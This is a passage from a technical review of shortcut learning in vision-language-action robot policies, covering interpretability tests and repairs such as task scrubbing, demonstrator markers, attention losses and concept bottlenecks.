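| Between image and instruction | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on the path from image to actions, which limits the role of language. The results on the Goal suite suggest that the instruction reaches the actions through the image tokens, which pick it up in the vision-language part of the model. The robot needs the instruction in that suite, yet it succeeds when its action tokens cannot attend to the text. It fails when the image and instruction tokens cannot exchange information, even though the action tokens can still attend to the instruction directly.

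This agrees well with Grant and colleagues' edits, which restored the goal at early layers of that part.

The drop to 39% on the long tasks is weaker evidence of reliance on language, because blocking only the instruction's words left success at 86%, while blocking only the start marker and the newline, which have no meaning for the task, reduced it to 57.5%. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every rollout when its action tokens could not attend to the prompt. Shi and colleagues caution that blocking shows which paths a policy needs under this intervention, and that testing whether the activity on a path is sufficient requires patching.

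Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the instruction's influence inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks, then patched in activations from the original instruction. Reversing directional words such as "left" had some of the largest effects, while naming an object absent from the scene had little effect. But they scored every output against the original demonstration, even when the new instruction called for a different movement. Their results therefore show that the words affect the action, but don't establish that the policy interprets them correctly.

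Their study also found that attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate applied earlier to driving planners, does not always approximate full patching well. Its estimates correlated with full patching at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5.

### Where unpatched policies reach

The best evidence for memorised places comes from experiments without patching. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO tasks, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's training place, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts. When the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene, π0.5 and related models tended to go to that object's training place, so the name appears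 to select a familiar location.

Grant and colleagues found that the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up, so the two studies disagree about how much the name matters. They agree more closely on the effect of moving objects. Grant and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% in the LIBERO-PRO position tests.

Some of π0.5's behaviour depends on seeing the target. When Shi and colleagues painted over the target in the images with the background colour, the model's average success rate in LIBERO fell from 86.6% to 10.2%. Painting the target black, which leaves its outline visible, reduced success to 40.8%. A policy that used the image only to recognise the scene might be less affected by the loss of one object, but the painted images were also unfamiliar, which could explain part of the drop.

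Coordinate replay therefore describes many LIBERO policies well, but it has not been shown to be a general property of VLAs. The unpatched policy on the UR10e is a counterexample, though Grant and colleagues give no success rate for it. A better internal test would move the target to a new place before restoring the goal in π0.5's vision-language part the way they did. The expert would then compute its movement from the live image. If the hand went to the old place, that would be evidence of a memorised location, and if it followed the target, the restored goal would be closer to "pick up this object".

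## Training a policy to use the intended concept

If engineers suspect that a policy goes to the bowl because the bowl was always beside the cup in the training demonstrations, they can collect demonstrations in which the two are apart, retrain the policy and repeat the test. If the robot's hand now follows the cup, the retraining has fixed the robot, and the result supports their diagnosis.

The support is much weaker if they check only that the robot succeeds more often. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera views of two tasks, as described earlier, SmolVLA did badly but never followed the misleading view. Training it with task scrubbing, a method explained below, still raised its success rate on these mismatched views from 10% to 73%. An engineer who looked only at success would have wrongly attributed this improvement to removing a shortcut that the policy didn't have.

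### Variety within datasets and overlap between them

Many policies learn from collections of datasets that different laboratories recorded. Xing and colleagues examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, and found little variety within each dataset and little overlap between them. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three picked up a coke can instead, although that task appears only in a different dataset from the spoon task.

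Their explanation is that the look of a scene reveals which dataset it came from, and therefore which task to do. Suppose two datasets contribute equally and have no camera views $v$ or object positions $u$ in common. If views and positions are independent within each dataset, the normalised mutual information between them is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two datasets, in bits. With one view and one position per dataset, $C=0$ and the measure is 1. With four equally common views and four positions in each, $C=8$ and it falls to a third.

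The shortcut remains despite that fall. $I(u,v)$ is one bit in both cases because the view still identifies the dataset. More variety within each dataset makes the shortcut a smaller part of what the policy has to learn, but only overlap between the datasets removes it.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object filmed from a second, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. People scored how far the robot carried out the task paired with the viewpoint in training, so the study measured reliance on viewpoint as well as task success.

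| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped views |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding a third object is the more interesting repair because its demonstrations never show the first two objects from the swapped viewpoints. The policy had to apply what it learned about viewpoints from the third object to the other two. The added demonstrations also gave it more practice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the synthetic images reduced the policy's reliance on the shortcut without adding any new movements.

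More variety can also hurt generalization. In simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, dropped to zero on new combinations because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

Tong and colleagues suspected that policies were using backgrounds, textures and lighting as cues. They generated versions of recorded demonstrations that changed the appearance but kept the motion, aiming for the invariance condition described earlier. With this synthetic data, π0's success at picking up a toy on a real robot rose from 5% to 85% against new backgrounds and from 40% to 70% in familiar scenes, with 20 trials per condition. The benefit therefore wasn't limited to new backgrounds. Because they measured only success, the results don't show whether π0 had used the old backgrounds as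 a cue.

They also warn that too much synthetic data destabilises training. On recorded scenes with a changed appearance, the policy's prediction error was 0.070 with real data alone and 0.001 with one or two synthetic demonstrations per real one. It jumped to 0.024 with three, which they call a "Decoherence Point". But with four it fell back to 0.0015, so the jump may have come from one bad training run rather than a threshold. Their other warning, that flaws in the generated videos can introduce new spurious correlations, is more plausible.

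### Asking the demonstrator what matters

Demonstrations alone may not reveal whether the bowl mattered, so Dai and colleagues have the demonstrator indicate which objects are relevant. In their method, CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on them and says things like "pick up the cup" while moving the arm. A segmentation model finds the marked and mentioned objects, and software blacks out the rest of each training image. It also paints over the markers, so that the robot doesn't learn to look for them.

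Training has two phases. First, an encoder $f$ turns the masked images $y'$ into features, some of which have to match the marker positions, and the policy learns to act on these features. Then a second network $c$ receives the full images $y$ and learns to produce the same features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum\lVert f(y')-c(y)\rVert^2 .$$

The robot uses only $c$ when it works alone, so it needs neither markers nor masks.

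The second phase could reintroduce the shortcut. If the bowl stood beside the cup in every recording, $c$ could derive the cup's position from the bowl's and still match the features perfectly. Extra recordings of the objects in new arrangements would prevent this, and they need markers but no demonstrated movements. CIVIL treats these recordings as optional, but they are probably essential when the demonstrations contain a perfect correlation.

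Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on four real tasks with a planted correlation, such as a yellow cup that always stood behind the button the robot had to press. When they broke the correlation, CIVIL succeeded more often than two other methods. They did not record whether the robots that failed had moved toward the yellow cup.

In a further study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, or 11 without. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary imitation. Some of this gain probably had little to do with shortcuts, because ordinary imitation failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, and CIVIL in 15%, even though the cup always started in the same place. Dai and colleagues say the markers made the robot more precise at steps like this.

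### Guiding attention and hiding a camera

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, also start from human annotations, but leave the policy's images unaltered. They train a small network to mark the task-relevant parts of an image. While fine-tuning the policy, they add a loss that pulls its attention $\bar a$ over the image patches towards the mask $w$:

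$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\left\lVert\frac{\bar a}{\sum_i\bar a_i}-\frac{w}{\sum_i w_i}\right\rVert^2 .$$

They then added irrelevant objects to eight simulated tasks. Averaged over the tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 41% of these cluttered scenes after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the extra loss. In the usual scenes, the extra loss raised its success rate from 83% to 88%. On five real tasks with unfamiliar distractions, it raised the average from 27% to 53%.

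The overlap between the policy's attention and human-drawn masks in cluttered scenes rose from 0.16 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Training optimised almost exactly this quantity, so the increase shows that the optimisation worked. Sun and colleagues present it as better visual grounding, but it doesn't show that the arm's movement now depends on the marked regions.

Increasing the instruction's measured influence may not be enough to make a policy follow it. Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from the action tokens to the image, hoping to make policies follow the instruction. By their measure, the instruction then accounted for over 90% of the combined influence of instruction and view on the action tokens' activations. But when the instruction and view went with different tasks, π0 still did the task that matched the view in 68% of rollouts, and π0.5 in 79%.

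Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AC-VLA*, suspect that the wrist camera lets a policy ignore the instruction. While the gripper carries a packet of cream cheese, this camera shows the packet up close. If the packet always went to the same place in training, the policy can predict the destination from that view. During training, they therefore hid the wrist view in the placing phases, when the gripper is closed, and kept it for reaching and grasping.

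With this change alone, π0.5's success rate on new combinations of familiar objects and destinations rose from 35.5% to 47.3% in one suite and from 46.6% to 67.0% in another. Its success rate on familiar tasks fell by about one percentage point. Splitting the demonstrations into separately labelled steps, with the wrist view left on, helped about as much (51.6% and 67.5%), so the wrist camera is at most part of the problem. The two changes together raised the success rates to 64.2% and 73.3%.

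Peng and colleagues report, as evidence of the shortcut, that removing the wrist view altogether cut success to below 3% in every LIBERO suite. But a robot that needs a close view to grasp things would fail in the same way. The main camera can also show what the gripper is carrying, so the mask weakens the cue without removing it. Peng and colleagues measured success and attention, but a direct test would count how often the robot carried an object to its old destination before and after the change.

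### Scrubbing the task from the image

A correlation in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but the pretrained network also affects whether the policy uses it. Gerigk and colleagues found that a version of SmolVLA built on an older vision-language model followed the camera view in 45% of mismatched rollouts, unlike SmolVLA itself, which was trained on the same demonstrations.

Task scrubbing works on the network. During training, a small classifier tries to tell from the image features which task the robot is doing. The classifier learns in the usual way, but the training program reverses its gradient before passing it back to the vision part, which in effect minimises

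$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error. The vision part has to support good movements while making the task hard to guess, which leaves the instruction as the easier source. Engineers have to label the tasks, but they don't have to know which visual cue gives each one away.

The table shows averages before and after scrubbing.

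| Cue | Policy | Followed the cue | Success, cue mismatched | Success, cue as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view (simulated) | π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| Camera view (simulated) | π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Background (simulated) | π0 | 100% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| Background (simulated) | π0.5 | 100% → 39% | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| Cup colour and towel (real) | SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 97.5% |

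For π0, this is unusually direct evidence because Gerigk and colleagues measured the reliance itself and found that it disappeared. The π0.5 results varied between training runs, which the averages don't show. On the camera-view test, scrubbing worked in two runs, but in the third the policy still followed the view about 90% of the time.

After training, new linear probes could still predict the task from the image features, so even policies that had stopped using the cue encoded it. Gerigk and colleagues think scrubbing works by constantly changing how the vision part of the policy encodes the cue, which makes the instruction the more stable signal.

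Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength $w$ for each policy and setting partly by its results on mismatched cues. Engineers who don't know what the shortcut is can't tune $w$ this way, and the researchers leave open how else to choose it. All the experiments also involved only two tasks at a time.

### Deciding through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* changes the policy's structure instead. One network $g$ estimates a list of named concepts from the image $o$, and a second function $f$ chooses the action from that list alone:

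$$\hat c=g(o),\qquad a=f(\hat c).$$

Training compares $\hat c$, the policy's list of predicted concepts, with concept labels. An engineer can then read the list, correct an entry and recompute the action. Motzkus and Bernhard, in contrast, had to find features in an already trained driving planner before they could suppress any.

The best-known case of such a correction comes from the video game Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents with several bottlenecks in a row, covering the properties of each object and the relations between objects. Using the named concepts, they found and corrected an agent that followed the opponent's paddle and not the ball. Nobody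 had noticed this problem before, although the game had been heavily studied. With an agent of this kind, engineers can remove the paddle from the list of concepts and train again.

Robots need the same kind of list for cluttered camera images. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose a robot's next skill, such as "open the microwave". A language model proposes concepts, people review them, and a vision-language model labels each training image yes or no for each concept. A network learns to predict these labels as values between 0 and 1, and a decision tree picks the skill by comparing the values with thresholds.

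In one case, the tree chose to open the microwave although the bread was already inside. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the value to 1 made the tree correctly choose to close the microwave.

The table shows how much of each task's skill sequence the methods chose correctly before their first mistake, when they also had information from the previous step.

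| Task | Decision tree on concepts | Linear rule on the same concepts | Vision-language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 94.9% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Heating bread | 84.6% | 79.7% | 68.0% |
| Preparing cola | 95.1% | 87.3% | 19.6% |
| Brewing coffee | 37.1% | 18.2% | 5.5% |

Wen and colleagues didn't compare the bottleneck with a network trained on the same recordings and skill labels but without concepts, so we can't tell how much the bottleneck reduces performance, if at all. The bottleneck also determines only which skill the robot uses. A separate controller carries out each skill, and the controller for "pick up the cup" could still steer the robot to the bowl.

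### Leakage

Even when every decision passes through the list, a concept's value can also encode information about something else, which is called *leakage*. Suppose that when the bread is inside, the value for "bread inside microwave" settles at 0.90 if the door is open and 0.95 if it is closed. Both count as a correct "yes", but a decision tree with a threshold at 0.92 would be using the value to tell whether the door is closed. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from image classification, where the value for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male".

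*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts, as with the door, from leakage about the task. A concept leaks about the task if its predicted value carries more information about the right output $Y$ than its true value does:

$$I(\hat c_i;Y)>I(c_i;Y).$$

Some designs also give $f$ a direct connection to the image, which bypasses the concepts altogether.

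Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the concepts less accurate and can improve the final decisions. Engineers can look for it by training one simple classifier to predict the output from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the predicted concept values. If the second is more accurate, the predicted values contain information beyond the intended concepts.

A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the task, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts its output from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can make its decisions without leaked information.

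*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before the decision. The values 0.90 and 0.95 then both become 1, which removes the information about the door. ConceptTree leaves room for leakage because its values are continuous, its thresholds can fall anywhere, and its training also rewards values that help predict the skill. Removing that reward made the decisions moderately worse, so the reward may improve the concepts or encourage leakage. Rounding the values would help distinguish between these explanations.

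Rounding can't fix a concept detector that relies on the wrong thing. If the bread always entered the microwave on a white plate during training, the detector for "bread inside microwave" may respond to the plate. In that case, its rounded answer will be wrong whenever the plate is empty.

### What a repair can leave behind or take away

An obvious objection to all these methods is that a policy may simply move on to another shortcut. Suppose that in the cup-and-bowl example the cup also always stood on a blue mat at position $m=c$, and the hand goes to

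$$h=w_1c+w_2(b-20)+w_3m,\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1.$$

Once the bowl moves independently in the demonstrations, a policy that fits them must have $w_2=0$. The other weights need only satisfy $w_1+w_3=1$, so the policy may now rely entirely on the mat. If it does, moving only the cup would show that the repair had failed, even though moving only the bowl would suggest that it had worked.

None of these studies reports one shortcut replacing another, but they mostly tested for the shortcut they were designed to remove. Scrubbed π0 never followed the camera view, yet it failed in 52% of rollouts with mismatched views and 31% of those with matched views. The difference could come from a second shortcut or from the unfamiliar combination of task and view.

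Repairs can also remove information that the robot needs. CIVIL blacks out whatever the demonstrator doesn't mark or mention, including a bowl that the arm should go around. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an essential object. Scrubbing discourages the vision part from encoding anything that distinguishes the tasks, which may be why π0.5's success rate fell by 40 percentage points with its usual backgrounds.

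Sun and colleagues found a related conflict between updates that would improve the policy's attention and updates that would improve its movements. The two conflicted in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable unless the researchers removed the conflicting part of the attention update. At those steps, the policy may have still been relying on a shortcut, or the masks may have left out something useful. The gradients alone are not enough to tell which.

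Hiding the wrist view only during placing limits the damage, since the robot keeps its close view for grasping. On a real arm, the full version of Peng and colleagues' method raised success on new combinations from 35% to 82.5% and lowered it on familiar tasks from 93.7% to 88.7%. If those rates held in everyday use, the method would raise the overall success rate once new combinations made up more than about a tenth of the robot's tasks.
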